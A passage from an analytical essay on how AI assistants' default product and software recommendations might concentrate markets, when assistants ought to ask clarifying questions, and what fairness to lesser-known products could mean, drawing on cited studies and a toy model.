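Rosen's condition that copies cost little to make fits software almost perfectly, since a library can serve another million projects at very little cost. It fits restaurants badly because their seating is limited. If an assistant sent every visitor in Bali to one café, the tables would fill up and most visitors would eat somewhere else. Shoes are in between, because a factory can expand but needs time and money.

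The advice is also easy to copy. A shop assistant who loves one brand of running shoe influences the customers of one shop, and other shop assistants have other favourites, but a language model can give the same advice to millions of people. This is the best reason to think that models' defaults matter more than the preferences of individual advisers ever did.

Adler's condition varies more by product. Programmers benefit from choosing a library that others use, because they can find tutorials, answers and colleagues who know it. A cat owner gains little from buying the same food as other cat owners. Assistants may weaken the effect for software, since a programmer can ask one about an obscure library that no colleague has heard of. But if a model writes better code with libraries that appear often in public code, programmers who use it still benefit from choosing a popular library, even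 if they never speak to its other users.

One large difference between the music experiment and AI assistants is how soon one person's choice can affect the next person's. In the experiment, each download could influence the next visitor. A language model's weights stay fixed until the developer trains it again, so one person's purchase can't change what the model recalls for the next. Web search can respond sooner, but only when someone writes about the product. A default therefore steadily pushes people towards one option, but their purchases can't reinforce it through the weights until a later model is trained.

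### How a default could strengthen itself

In the feedback argument, this snowballing would happen in four steps, each of which could fail. People adopt an assistant's default, their use of it produces more text about it, developers train the next model on that text, and that model chooses the option even more often.

Coding agents' choices are the most likely to be adopted, because the agents can install them themselves. Shoppers can ignore an assistant's recommendation. Fleder and Hosanagar cite a 2004 experiment by Senecal and Nantel in which online recommendations influenced people's choices, sometimes more than human advice did, but the experiment is old and tested a different kind of system.

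Whether adoption produces text depends on the product. Every public project that uses a software library adds code that a later model might learn from, but code inside companies usually stays private. Most people who buy cat food write nothing about it. Some of those who do write about a product complain, which could make a model less likely to recommend it.

The new text also has to affect the next model. Developers filter their training text and decide how much of each kind to use, so if the public code that uses a library doubles, the model may not see the library twice as often in training. Later stages of training can also change what the model recommends. In Parikh's study of brands, preference optimization shifted the recommendations in three open training pipelines. But in Parikh's word census, supervised fine-tuning changed one-word answers the most, and the later stages changed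 them little.

Even if all of this holds, the argument also requires that a model recommend popular options at rates above their market shares. If a model recommended each option exactly in proportion to its market share, following its advice would leave the shares unchanged.

### A toy model of the loop

A simple calculation shows how much depends on this assumption. It is an illustration with invented numbers, and it doesn't estimate any real market. Let s be an option's market share, and a the fraction of purchases that follow an assistant's advice. The exponent γ (gamma) describes how strongly the assistant favours options that are already large. After one round, which could stand for one generation of models, the new share is

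(1 − a) × s + a × s^γ / Σ s^γ,

where the sum covers all the options. The fraction has the same form as the temperature rule for sampling, with γ in place of 1/T. If a model's probabilities matched the market shares exactly, sampling from it at a temperature of one third would therefore give γ = 3.

The table starts from shares of 40%, 35% and 25%, and sets a to 0.3.

| What the assistant does | First option | Second option | Third option | Gini |
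|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting shares | 40.0% | 35.0% | 25.0% | 0.10 |
| γ = 3, after one round | 43.7% | 35.0% | 21.3% | 0.15 |
| γ = 3, after five rounds | 73.3% | 20.1% | 6.6% | 0.44 |
| γ = 1, after any number of rounds | 40.0% | 35.0% | 25.0% | 0.10 |
| γ = 0.5, after one round | 39.0% | 34.8% | 26.2% | 0.09 |
| Always names the first option, after one round | 58.0% | 24.5% | 17.5% | 0.27 |
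| Always names the second option, after one round | 28.0% | 54.5% | 17.5% | 0.25 |

The leader gains share when γ is above 1, and shares become more even when γ is below 1. In the last row, the assistant favours a smaller rival, as models do when they recommend Firefox over Chrome. The original leader loses share, but the market ends up almost as concentrated as when the assistant always names the leader.

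The result also depends heavily on a, the share of all purchases that follow the assistant. If a is 3%, one round with γ = 3 raises the leader's share by just 0.4 points. Surveys of AI shopping don't measure a, because they count people who have ever bought something on a chatbot's advice rather than purchases.

The figure for five rounds probably overstates the danger, because the model assumes that the other 70% of purchases follow the previous round's shares. If those buyers kept to their original tastes, as in Fleder and Hosanagar's model, the leader's share could never exceed 58%. The music experiment suggests that real buyers fall somewhere between these two assumptions, since people who saw others' choices were influenced by them but still avoided the worst songs.

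### Better code for popular languages

The most direct evidence for the feedback argument in software is that models write better code in popular languages. *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants* is named after the sociologists' term for processes in which the rich get richer. The researchers asked five models to solve 3,011 problems from LeetCode, a programming practice website, in each of nine languages. The site automatically checked all 135,495 answers. The table shows the share that passed on the first attempt for three of the models and six of the languages, along with each language's rank in TIOBE, an index of programming language popularity.

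| Language | TIOBE rank, June 2025 | DeepSeek-V3 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 1 | 79.8% | 67.9% | 42.0% |
| C | 3 | 67.8% | 58.6% | 38.4% |
| Go | 7 | 76.8% | 50.2% | 39.2% |
| Rust | 13 | 71.2% | 51.8% | 24.0% |
| Erlang | 46 | 24.3% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Racket | Unranked | 20.8% | 17.1% | 2.0% |

Most of the failures in Erlang and Racket were compile errors, meaning the code wasn't valid in the language. This fits the researchers' explanation that the models had seen too little code in these languages. But two of the five models failed every Erlang problem, which might reflect a consistent formatting mistake as well as a lack of skill.

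The researchers report that DeepSeek-V3's success rate was 44.8 points higher for the five popular languages than for the other four, but their own success rates give a gap of 28 points, nearly all of it from Erlang and Racket. DeepSeek-V3 averaged 74% on Go and Rust, only about two points below its average for the popular languages, and did better on both than on C. Popularity therefore seems to matter a great deal for very rare languages and much less once a language has a moderate following. The two other models in the table had more trouble with Rust, so how popular a language needs to be differs between models.

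In the same study's test of frameworks, coding tools built 17 applications, such as a cinema ticket booking system, with each of six software combinations. The experimenter specified the combination and then only passed error messages back to the tool. Established combinations, such as React with Express, usually worked within three attempts. Two newer ones, Svelte with FastAPI and SolidJS with Actix, often needed more than five attempts or never worked.

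Popularity alone doesn't explain these results. The researchers counted more GitHub stars for FastAPI than for Django (about 89,000 against 85,000), yet applications built with Django were much more successful. Django is older, so more code that uses it may have accumulated, and the amount of code may influence a model more than the number of stars.

A programmer whose assistant keeps failing with SolidJS has a good reason to switch to React, and such switching would be the adoption step in the feedback argument. But the researchers chose the language or framework in advance and measured whether the code worked, so they did not observe anyone switching. They acknowledge that they can't separate any amplification by AI from the advantages that popular languages already had.

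### Small gaps between rival libraries

Most programmers choose between options that are much closer than Python and Racket. In *Rethinking Technology Stack Selection with AI Coding Proficiency*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) compared how well models use competing Python libraries. They collected 170 libraries for 61 kinds of task and had six models write code with each, producing 25,500 responses. They scored each response from 0 to 100 by averaging separate scores for correctness, performance, maintainability, readability and reliability. Another model supplied three of those five scores.

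The researchers report that scores for code using rival libraries can differ by up to 84%. This figure comes from one pair of responses by GPT-4o, which had to convert a map file to a different coordinate system. Its code using GDAL scored 90.28, while its code using Shapely scored 48.83 and contained a syntax error. When the researchers repeated the same two prompts, the scores differed by at most about 20%.

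Large gaps were uncommon overall. The researchers compared 188 pairs of competing libraries on each of the six models, and the gap was large enough to count as significant by their standard in 11.17% of comparisons.

Which library worked better also depended on the model. In 86.17% of the pairs, at least two models performed better with different libraries. If each model's result had been an independent coin toss, this would have happened in about 97% of the pairs. The models' results therefore agree somewhat more often than chance, but most libraries have no consistent advantage across models.

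This is fairly strong evidence against a general Matthew effect among established libraries, because a feedback loop can entrench one library only if most assistants favour it. Zhang and colleagues warn that a gap in quality could start such a loop, but the gaps they measured don't show that more popular libraries have the advantage. Better prompts also narrowed the gaps, so a library's maker might reduce its disadvantage by giving agents good instructions.

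### Whether different assistants give the same answer

Competition between assistants could limit their effect on a market. In the toy model, if three equally popular assistants each name a different option, one round changes the shares from 40%, 35% and 25% to 38%, 34.5% and 27.5%, which is slightly more even. If all three name the first option, its share rises to 58%. The fourth premise therefore depends as much on whether the assistants agree as on how many people use them.

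Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, argue that models agree far too much. They collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to 100 open-ended requests from real users. They then converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. For two embeddings u and v, the similarity is the cosine of the angle between them,

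(u · v) / (|u| × |v|),

which is 1 when they point in the same direction. The average similarity between two different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. In one case, two models from Alibaba wrote exactly the same motto for a social media page about success and wealth.

A similarity of 0.8 is hard to interpret without knowing how similar two different answers would be. Jiang and colleagues used answers to unrelated requests as a reference, and those scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, point out that any two answers to one request share a topic and often a format. They found that 20% to 32% of pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request scored above 0.8. The pairs in the original study passed that threshold two to three times as often, so some excess similarity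 remains, but much less than the raw scores suggest.

Reading what the answers say avoids this problem. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 newer models and had another model label what each one compared time to. Of these, 80.5% compared time to a river. The rest varied, and included a pickpocket, a glacier and a calligrapher. The researchers conclude that different prompts can bring out alternatives that models already produce occasionally. If the same is true of shopping, a model that leaves a small brand out of most answers could still recommend it when prompted differently.

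Parikh's word census, which counts exact matches, also found strong agreement. In 28 of the 96 categories, one word made up at least 80% of all answers from 105 models. For car brands, 94% of the answers were Toyota.

People agree with one another much less than the models do. Parikh compared the models with surveys in which American students listed examples of a category, using each student's first answer. The models' answers were more concentrated than the students' in 18 of the 20 comparable categories. For trees, 95% of the models' answers were "oak", compared with 31% of the students'. In 14 categories with complete survey data, Parikh gave each model one vote and calculated the effective number of answers, meaning the number of equally common answers that would give the same variety. It was 2.2 for the models and 8.9 for the students.

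The comparison is rough because the surveys date from around 2004 and asked for a list instead of a single word. Naming something also differs from recommending it, and models' answers agree slightly less on recommendations. Still, Parikh reasonably concludes that asking three assistants in the hope of getting a second opinion is much like asking one assistant three times.

Coding agents agree less than this would suggest. In categories where Codex and Claude Code had the same favourite, it was almost always to write the feature without any outside product. That choice takes sales away from every maker in the category.

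### What happens when the favourites change

Nearly all of this evidence concerns the quality of code or the content of answers, so it doesn't show that assistants have changed anyone's market share. TypeScript's rise to first place on GitHub is one of the few relevant facts about actual use, and it doesn't fit a simple feedback loop. The older models that Twist and colleagues tested mostly wrote Python, but TypeScript took the lead. This is weak evidence against the loop, because assistants may also have contributed to TypeScript's growth, and Python might have grown more slowly without them.

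A loop also requires each generation of models to favour roughly the same options as the last, and the evidence on this is mixed. Parikh asked 41 models the same 31 questions twice, about three months apart, and the most common answer across all models changed in only two categories. This shows stability in models already on the market, but it doesn't show whether a new generation favours the same options as the last.

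Parikh found that successive generations of GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models moved closer to the answers that most models give, while some of the newest Claude models moved away from them. After accounting for model size, there was no clear overall trend. In software, Claude Code's newer models chose Redis, a well-established product, half as often as older ones did and wrote more of their own code.

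Changes like these make permanent entrenchment less likely, but assistants can still harm makers. In the toy model, suppose one generation always names the second option and the next always names the third. The shares go from 40%, 35% and 25% to roughly 20%, 38% and 42%. The original leader is now last, although no product has become better or worse. This is closer to the unpredictability in the music experiment than to entrenchment. A large company could probably survive a few bad years until a new model favours it again, while a small one might not.

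Changes in defaults between models also offer a way to test whether defaults affect markets. When a new model stops choosing one library and starts choosing another, researchers could compare downloads of both before and after its release, along with downloads of similar libraries that the new model chooses about as often as the old one did. A shift that began within weeks of the release would be good evidence that people adopt the default. Researchers would also need to count the projects that keep using each library, because an agent testing its code can install the same library a hundred times for a single user.

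## When the popular choice serves the user

An assistant that recommends the same running shoe by default to a million people may hurt rival makers but still give most of those people good advice. Judging whether a default serves users requires a standard that doesn't depend on market share. A user-aligned default is the option the user would choose if they were well informed, given what the assistant knows about them. The definition requires the user to be well informed because a runner who likes a shoe for its adverts might reject it after learning that the sole wears out in three months. It doesn't address what assistants owe to makers.

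An assistant rarely knows which option that is, so it has to work with averages. Let b(u) be the probability that the person asking is a user of kind u, and V(u, x) the value of option x to that kind of user. The best default is the option x with the highest

Σ b(u) × V(u, x).

The option with the highest average value isn't always the most common favourite. In the earlier example of 100 users, the first option was best for 40 people and the second for 35. Suppose the first is a racing shoe, worth 1 to those 40 and 0.2 to everyone else, and the second is an all-round shoe, worth 1 to those 35 and 0.8 to everyone else. The racing shoe averages 0.52 and the all-round shoe 0.87. So even an assistant that knows nothing about the user can do better than recommending the most common favourite.

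### When a question is worth its cost

The assistant can also ask the user a question before choosing. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu et al., 2026) gives a rule for when it should. The assistant estimates the value of the best option it could choose now. It then estimates the value of the best option it could choose after each possible answer, and averages these values, weighted by how likely each answer is. The difference between this average and the first estimate is the value of the question, and the assistant should ask only if that value outweighs the time and effort the question would take the user. If the assistant would choose the same shoe whatever the runner answered, the question has no value, even if the answer would reveal a lot about the runner.

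Suppose the popular shoe suits 60% of users fully and gives the rest 0.4 of the value. Its average value is

0.60 × 1 + 0.40 × 0.4 = 0.76.

If one question always identifies the right shoe, asking first is worth 1 minus the inconvenience of the question, so asking is better when that inconvenience is less than 0.24. In general, if the default suits a share q of users and is worth v to the rest, the threshold is (1 − q) × (1 − v). The table shows the results of changing one assumption at a time.

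| Situation | Value of the default | Ask if the question costs less than |
|---|---|---|
| Suits 60%, others get 0.4 | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| Suits 95% | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| Suits 40% | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| Others get 0.9 | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| Others suffer harm worth −1 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Others all switch later, at a cost of 0.1 | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| Only half of the others switch | 0.86 | 0.14 |

Differences in taste matter only if a mismatch leaves the user worse off. If the other 40% would be nearly as happy with the popular shoe, the assistant has little reason to ask which one they prefer. The default is also safer when users can switch later, but much less so if they don't get round to it.

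The amount at stake grows with the price of the item. 0.24 of the value is $1.20 for a $5 cable and $240 for a $1,000 laptop, but answering the question takes twenty seconds in either case.

Dong and colleagues had language models apply the rule to guessing games, medical diagnosis, flights and online shopping. For the shopping test, they removed details such as colour and size from the requests. The method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 combinations of task and penalty for asking a question.

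The model has to supply the probabilities itself, though, and popularity bias can skew them. If an assistant believes that the popular shoe suits 80% of users when it suits 60%, it will value the question at 0.12 instead of 0.24. An assistant that overrates the popular option will therefore ask too rarely to discover its mistake.

### Four ways to answer

Giving the majority's choice requires no effort from the user and is worth 0.76 in the example. The other policies need more information, from the context or the user.

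Inferring the user's needs from context is just as quick and can work better. If earlier messages let the assistant pick the right shoe for 80% of users, the average rises to 0.88, and asking a question could add at most 0.12. But inference can also lead to stereotyping. Chen and colleagues found that models recommended more expensive restaurants to richer people even when everyone had the same budget.

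A short list works well for people who don't know which details matter. Someone who has never heard of trail shoes can't ask for them, but can recognize that they need them after reading "this one grips better on mud". If 90% of users picked the right shoe from such a list, it would be worth 0.94, minus the effort of reading it. A list of three famous road shoes with a sentence of praise for each would help much less, because it wouldn't tell users how to choose.

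Asking first gets the most information from people who reply, but some won't. If 24% of users leave when they get a question instead of an answer, asking first is no better than the default, even if answering the question takes no time or effort.

Assistants can avoid that loss by giving a default and asking a question together, as they already do in most product recommendations. If a random quarter of users reply, the average rises from 0.76 to 0.82, before counting the effort of replying. If that quarter all come from the 40% whom the default doesn't suit, the average rises to 0.91. An assistant can encourage those users to reply by stating its assumption, for example "I've assumed you run on roads".

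### What popularity is evidence of

Popular options are often good defaults. A programmer who uses PostgreSQL can find help easily and connect it to nearly any hosting service. If a popular product has a serious fault, an earlier buyer has usually found it and complained about it. A familiar choice also saves the user the effort of comparing alternatives. These benefits should count as part of the option's value to the user.

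The case against popular defaults is that an option may have many users for reasons other than its quality. Its maker may have advertised heavily, or it may have come first and switching is a nuisance. It may also be popular with people whose needs differ from this user's. For example, an assistant can infer little from Chrome's share of desktop use about which browser suits someone whose main concern is privacy.

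Popularity can also come from earlier defaults, because people tend to keep what they are given. In *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003), Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked 161 people online whether they would be organ donors. 42% agreed when they had to opt in, 82% remained donors when that was the default, and 79% agreed when they had to choose without a default.

The last figure is the most useful because it shows which default matched people's own choices. Without it, the 42% who opted in would look like evidence that most people didn't want to donate. Similarly, a count of people who use a preinstalled browser doesn't show how many would have chosen it themselves.

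Johnson and Goldstein suggest three reasons people keep defaults: changing a default takes effort, people may read it as a recommendation, and giving up what they already have can feel like a loss. When an assistant recommends a shoe, mainly the second reason applies, because the user still has to buy it. All three can apply when a coding agent chooses a database, because the agent may install it and build on it before the programmer has thought about the choice.

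*Libertarian Paternalism* (2003), by Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, offers three rules of thumb for setting defaults that help people without removing their freedom to choose. A planner can pick what most people would choose if they had to decide explicitly, require an explicit decision, or pick the default that the fewest people opt out of. AI developers could apply the last rule by counting how often programmers replace a library or database that an agent chose. But a low count might only show that programmers felt stuck, since replacing a database after a month of work takes a lot of effort.

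### Defaults that make people speak up

When a contract leaves something out, a court can fill the gap with the term most parties would have wanted, much as an assistant might name the majority's choice. Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner argued in *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts* (1989) that the law should sometimes instead set a term the parties don't want, to push a better-informed party to reveal what it knows. They called this a penalty default.

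One example is *Hadley v Baxendale*, an English case of 1854. A mill stood idle because a carrier was late delivering its broken crankshaft to the engineers who were to make a new one. The court refused to make the carrier pay for the lost profits because the carrier could not have foreseen them. This rule gives customers who stand to lose an unusual amount a reason to tell the carrier beforehand, and the carrier can then take more care or charge more.

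Like the mill's owners, a runner with a foot injury is the only one who knows that the usual assumption is wrong. But a deliberately bad recommendation would make a poor penalty default. Users mostly leave out their needs because they don't know which ones matter, not because they are hiding them, and many wouldn't notice that the recommendation was bad. If the assistant states its assumption instead, the injured runner has the same reason to speak, and no one else is penalized.

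### What developers tell their models to do

Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for its models' behaviour, an assistant should weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of asking the user. It should look for missing information in the context, in files or on the web before asking. Unless a mistake would be too serious or the task is too unclear, it should attempt an answer and tell the user what information would improve it.

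OpenAI's examples show when an assistant should assume the most likely meaning and when it should ask. If a user wants to know about popular colleges in Rochester, the assistant should assume Rochester, New York, and mention that the user may have meant another Rochester. If a user asks for the roster of "the giants", it should ask which of three sports teams they mean, unless it already knows that they follow one of them. If a user wants help with a Valentine's card for their husband, it should ask about tone and shared memories, because a generic card would be little use. A wrong guess about the city or the team would be equally easy to correct, so those two cases seem to differ in whether one meaning is much more likely than the others.

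For agents, OpenAI adds that the assistant and the user should agree on a scope, including how much the agent may spend and when it must stop for approval. In one example, the agent lists its assumptions about a business trip, such as non-stop flights and a limit of $4,000, and asks for corrections before it books anything. A separate rule forbids the assistant to pursue revenue for OpenAI, which would rule out recommending the company's products to make it money.

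These rules date from October 2025. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe an August 2026 update that covered teenagers, false premises and the limits of a model's abilities, along with a few unspecified small changes. None of the specified changes concerns unclear requests.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) relies more on the model's judgement. Claude should look for the most plausible interpretation of what the user wants, taking the words neither too literally nor too liberally, and ask when there is "genuine ambiguity". It should also respect standards that users wouldn't think to mention. Someone who wants a bug fixed, for example, probably doesn't want the program rewritten in another language. Anthropic also warns against assuming too much about what the user "really" wants.

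Neither company's rule on unclear requests mentions popularity. An assistant could follow either rule and still name the same famous shoe every time, as long as it explained its assumptions and asked for clarification when the request was ambiguous enough.

Models also don't always follow such rules. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, tested OpenAI's models on 596 short conversations covering the whole *Model Spec*, with another OpenAI model as the grader. GPT-4o complied in 72% of them and GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. These overall scores don't show how well the models follow the rule on clarifying questions, and the test didn't cover agents.

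### Whether models ask when they should

Older models almost never asked for clarification when a factual question was ambiguous. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 1,000 questions. More than half were ambiguous, such as "Who played Annie?", which has different answers for different film versions. The models typically answered over 95% of the time, and none asked a clarifying question about more than roughly 5% of the ambiguous ones. They asked even less when the prompt included relevant Wikipedia passages.

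When the researchers instead asked the models whether each question was ambiguous, most models correctly labeled 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. Su and Cardie conclude that models notice ambiguity but don't show it. This is only partly convincing, because most of the models also called many clear questions ambiguous. A model that labels nearly everything ambiguous would score well on the ambiguous questions even if it couldn't tell them from clear ones.

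These rates are far below those for shopping, where ChatGPT and Gemini asked a question in more than 80% of the answers that recommended a product. The shopping tests used newer consumer AI products. People also expect a shop assistant to ask about their needs, whereas someone who asks who played Annie probably expects a name.

Agents seldom ask either, even though their mistakes can do more harm. Claude Code, for instance, asked in about 6% of its responses to Ong and Vikati's prompts. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a broader test, used 48 computer tasks and six incomplete versions of each, in which the goal, context or constraints were ambiguous or missing. It tested five models in four harnesses, the software that manages a model's context and tools, over 20,160 runs. On the incomplete versions, agents asked in 8.5% to 10.7% of runs in three of the harnesses and 26.6% in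 the fourth. How often agents asked depended more on the harness than on the model.

Nobody replied to the agents' questions, so Huang and colleagues estimated the effect of a full reply. They replaced the result of each run that included a question with the same system's average result on the complete version of the task. The table shows some of the results.

| What the request left out | Finished the task | Finished it within the constraints | Estimate with full replies |
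|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 76.5% | – |
| The goal | 13.8% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context, such as which data to use | 21.0% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| The constraints | 77.5% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

Agents finished as many tasks when the request left out the constraints as when it included them, but they always broke at least one constraint that had been left out. That result is harsh, since the request hadn't mentioned the restrictions the agents were tested on. The small estimated gain is more informative because it implies that agents asked for clarification in only about one in twenty of these runs, probably because they could finish without it. Many default choices also let an agent finish without asking. If a programmer forgets to say that the company doesn't allow paid services, an agent can add one and the program will work.

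Asking more often isn't enough. In *LHAW* (2026), a test of long tasks with details removed, GPT-5.2 asked the most questions. On one set of programming tasks, being able to ask raised its success rate by 22 points to 91%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 79% of the same tasks without asking and gained nothing from being able to ask. On a set of office tasks, Gemini 3 Pro asked in only 18% of trials but gained more per question than any other model.

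Simply instructing a model to ask clarifying questions can also backfire. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models prompted this way either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to recover the missing detail. They propose a training method with separate rewards for when to ask and how. It scores a question by how much the user's reply raises the probability of the correct answer, so a question that gets a useless reply receives little reward.

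Other training methods show similar promise. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026), researchers removed details from complete requests and trained a model to recover them from a simulated user who knew the full request. The model then produced better results with real people too. An agent trained with the method in *CLEAT* (2026) asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions. Across both vague and clear instructions, it correctly judged whether to ask 83.95% of the time.

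### Four hard cases

When a beginner asks which programming language to learn first, Python is a good default because it has plenty of tutorials and people to ask, and much of what a beginner learns carries over to other languages. Most technical questions wouldn't help the assistant choose, because a beginner couldn't answer them. But the assistant can recommend Python and ask in the same message what the user wants to make, since someone who wants to build iPhone apps should probably start with Swift.

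A company wants a trading system with very low latency (delay). General popularity is a bad guide here because the request rules out slow languages, yet the older models that Twist and colleagues tested often wrote Python for projects of this kind. Popularity among engineers who build fast trading systems is a better guide, and it points to C++. Rewriting the system later would be expensive, so the assistant should ask whether "low" means thousandths or millionths of a second. It shouldn't need to ask which languages the team knows if it can read the company's existing code.

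When an assistant recommends a moisturizer for sensitive skin, avoiding a bad reaction matters more than pleasing the average user. Say a bestseller suits 95% of these users, for a value of 1, and gives the other 5% a rash, for a value of −1. Its average value is 0.90. A plain, fragrance-free cream worth 0.95 to everyone is a better default, even if most people would slightly prefer the bestseller. The assistant should still ask about known allergies, but many people with sensitive skin can't name the ingredient that causes their reaction, so the default has to be safe even if the user doesn't answer.

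The last case is an agent that needs a decision while its user is away. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models an agent that can search old records for a missing detail, ask the user, or do other work. Each failed search makes the next one less likely to succeed. If there is a 50% chance that the records contain the detail, and a search finds it half the time when it is there, the first search has a 25% chance of success, the second 17% and the third 10%. A user who is available in one period out of ten takes ten periods to reply on average, but the wait wastes little time if the agent has other work. An agent with more unrelated work can therefore do better by asking sooner, and it can withdraw the question if it finds the answer first.

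The agent in this model can't finish a task by guessing, but a real coding agent can, so it also has to judge which guesses are easy to undo. If the user hasn't named a database, the agent could install PostgreSQL, keep the code that depends on it in one place, and leave a note explaining the choice. If the project needs a payment company that requires a one-year contract, the agent should prepare a comparison and leave the signing until the user is back.

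## What fairness to the less-known options would require

An agent that compares payment companies and leaves the contract for its user to sign protects the user from a bad deal, but it does nothing for a small company that it left out of the comparison. Whether assistants owe such a company anything is a separate question, and the possible answers range from no duty at all to giving equal options an equal chance.

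### Equal chances for equal options

The least demanding standard is that options that would serve the user equally well should have the same chance of being named. Choosing among them at random doesn't make users worse off. If ten moisturizers would each satisfy 90% of the people who ask, 90% end up satisfied whether the assistant always names one brand or picks at random. But random picks give each brand about a tenth of the recommendations, instead of giving one brand all of them.

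The models that Chu and Hou tested seem to fail this standard, because they chose the one real brand in every tie. But a familiar name is itself some evidence in a product's favour, so those products were not really equal. A choice between two established brands with similar reviews would be a better test.

Under this standard, a tiny difference in quality can also deprive an option of every recommendation. If one moisturizer satisfies 90% of people and another 89.9%, they don't count as equal, and the assistant can always recommend the first. A developer can soften this by treating options as tied when they fall within some margin of the best, and users then lose no more than that margin on average. In the earlier example of 100 users, the three options are best for 40, 35 and 25 people, so a margin of five points ties the first two. If the assistant names each of them half the time, an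 expected 37.5 people get their best option, compared with 40 if it always names the first.

### Exposure in proportion to merit

A more demanding standard gives every option exposure in proportion to how good it is. Singh and Joachims (2018) developed this standard for ranked lists in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*. Search engines traditionally sort results by their probability of being relevant, which is best for users, but Singh and Joachims object that this can turn a tiny difference in merit into a large difference in opportunity.

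In an example from Singh and Joachims, a website shows employers six job applicants. The three men are relevant to 80%, 79% and 78% of employers, and the three women to 77%, 76% and 75%. Sorting by relevance puts all the men first. If employers' attention to position j falls off as 1/log(1 + j), a common assumption, the women get much less attention than the men, although their average relevance is only three percentage points lower. Singh and Joachims say the women get 30% less, but their formula gives about 45% less.

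Let P(i, j) be the probability that item i appears in position j, and v(j) the attention that position receives. An item's exposure is

Σ P(i, j) × v(j),

summed over the positions. For two groups A and B with average merits U(A) and U(B), the standard requires

Exposure(A) / U(A) = Exposure(B) / U(B).

A group can be a single product or all the products of one maker. The algorithm finds the most useful mixture of rankings that satisfies the rule, then draws one ranking from it at random for each user.

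Singh and Joachims also tested a cruder rule that gives both groups equal average exposure whatever their merit. For a set of near-identical applicants, this lowered the usefulness of the ranking from 3.8193 to 3.8031 on a standard scale, a loss of 0.4%. But the rule would mix the groups in the same way if one were relevant to about 80% of employers and the other to about 2%, and the ranking would then lose about a fifth of its usefulness. Making exposure proportional to merit avoids most of that loss.

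When an assistant names only one option, each option's exposure is its chance of being named. Proportional exposure then means the earlier lottery with chances of 40%, 35% and 25%, which gives an expected 34.5% of users their best option, compared with 40% if the assistant always names the first. The conflict between users and makers shrinks when the assistant names more options. If it lists all three, every user sees their best one, and the makers compete only over the order.

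Singh and Joachims later loosened the rule. The survey *Fairness in Ranking* (2021) describes their newer version, in which a better item may not receive more exposure per unit of merit than a worse one. A lottery with equal chances also passes this test, because the weaker option may get more than its proportional share. Of all the policies that pass, the proportional lottery serves users best.

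Both versions need a measure of merit, and different measures can reverse the result. In the earlier example, the racing shoe is the favourite of 40% of users and has an average value of 0.52, while the all-round shoe is the favourite of 35% and has an average value of 0.87. If merit is the number of people who like a shoe best, the racing shoe deserves 53% of the two shoes' combined exposure. If merit is average value, it deserves 37%. Singh and Joachims assume that the true merits are known but acknowledge that estimates may be biased. An assistant that knows a small brand only from three forum posts may underrate it, and "proportional" exposure would then give the brand less than it deserves.

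Attention is hard to measure as well. According to *Fairness of Exposure in Light of Incomplete Exposure Estimation* (2022), earlier work found that an item that stands out visually can draw more attention than its position predicts. An assistant's use of the phrase "my pick would be" may likewise draw extra attention to one product in a list of five.

### Exposure in proportion to market share

Market share is easier to look up than merit, but it can be a poor benchmark. Rienecker and colleagues checked their results against market data. They note that the ten largest running-shoe brands by global sales include four American, three European and three Asian companies, while the models mostly recommended American ones. But this comparison counts each company once, however much it sells. For weekend trips, they used a list of the cities that international travellers visit most, eight of which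 are in Asia, but that list is a poor guide for someone planning a weekend away from Sweden or Ohio.

A worse problem with using market share as a standard of fairness is that an assistant that follows it leaves every maker's position unchanged, including positions gained through advertising or an early start. It would never recommend a new product, which has no market share yet.

Recommending options in proportion to market share doesn't reliably serve users either. Suppose the three options have market shares of 70%, 20% and 10%. Recommending them at random in those proportions gives 37.5% of users their best option. If the shares were reversed, with 70% for the option that suits the fewest people, the figure would be 28.5%. Market share is more useful as a warning sign, because a large gap between a product's share of sales and its share of recommendations is a reason to look for a cause.

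### A guaranteed chance for newcomers

A new option's merit is unknown until somebody tries it, so no rule based on merit can help it before then. One solution is to guarantee new options some recommendations.

Suppose the usual default satisfies 40% of the people who ask. A new product has a 10% chance of being excellent, in which case it would satisfy 50%, and otherwise it would satisfy 10%. On average it satisfies 14%, so if the assistant recommends it to 1,000 people, the expected number satisfied falls by 260. But 1,000 trials are more than enough to find out which kind of product it is. If it is excellent, the assistant can satisfy 100,000 more people in every million requests that follow. Even with a 90% chance that it isn't, the expected gain is 10,000 per million.

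A trial of fixed size is therefore worthwhile for users, but a permanent quota is not. Reserving 5% of recommendations for a product that has already proved poor would fail 15,000 people in every million for as long as the quota lasted. Exploration through a trial also benefits the newcomer, but Singh and Joachims treat it as a service to users, since it improves later recommendations, and distinguish it from fairness to the items.

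The calculation assumes that the assistant finds out whether people were satisfied. Most buyers in Tannenbaum's conversations never wrote back, and buyers who do reply may be unusually pleased or annoyed. Trials also suit some products better than others. Trying an unfamiliar USB cable carries little risk, but an untested cream for sensitive skin could hurt the people who try it.

### No duty beyond serving the user

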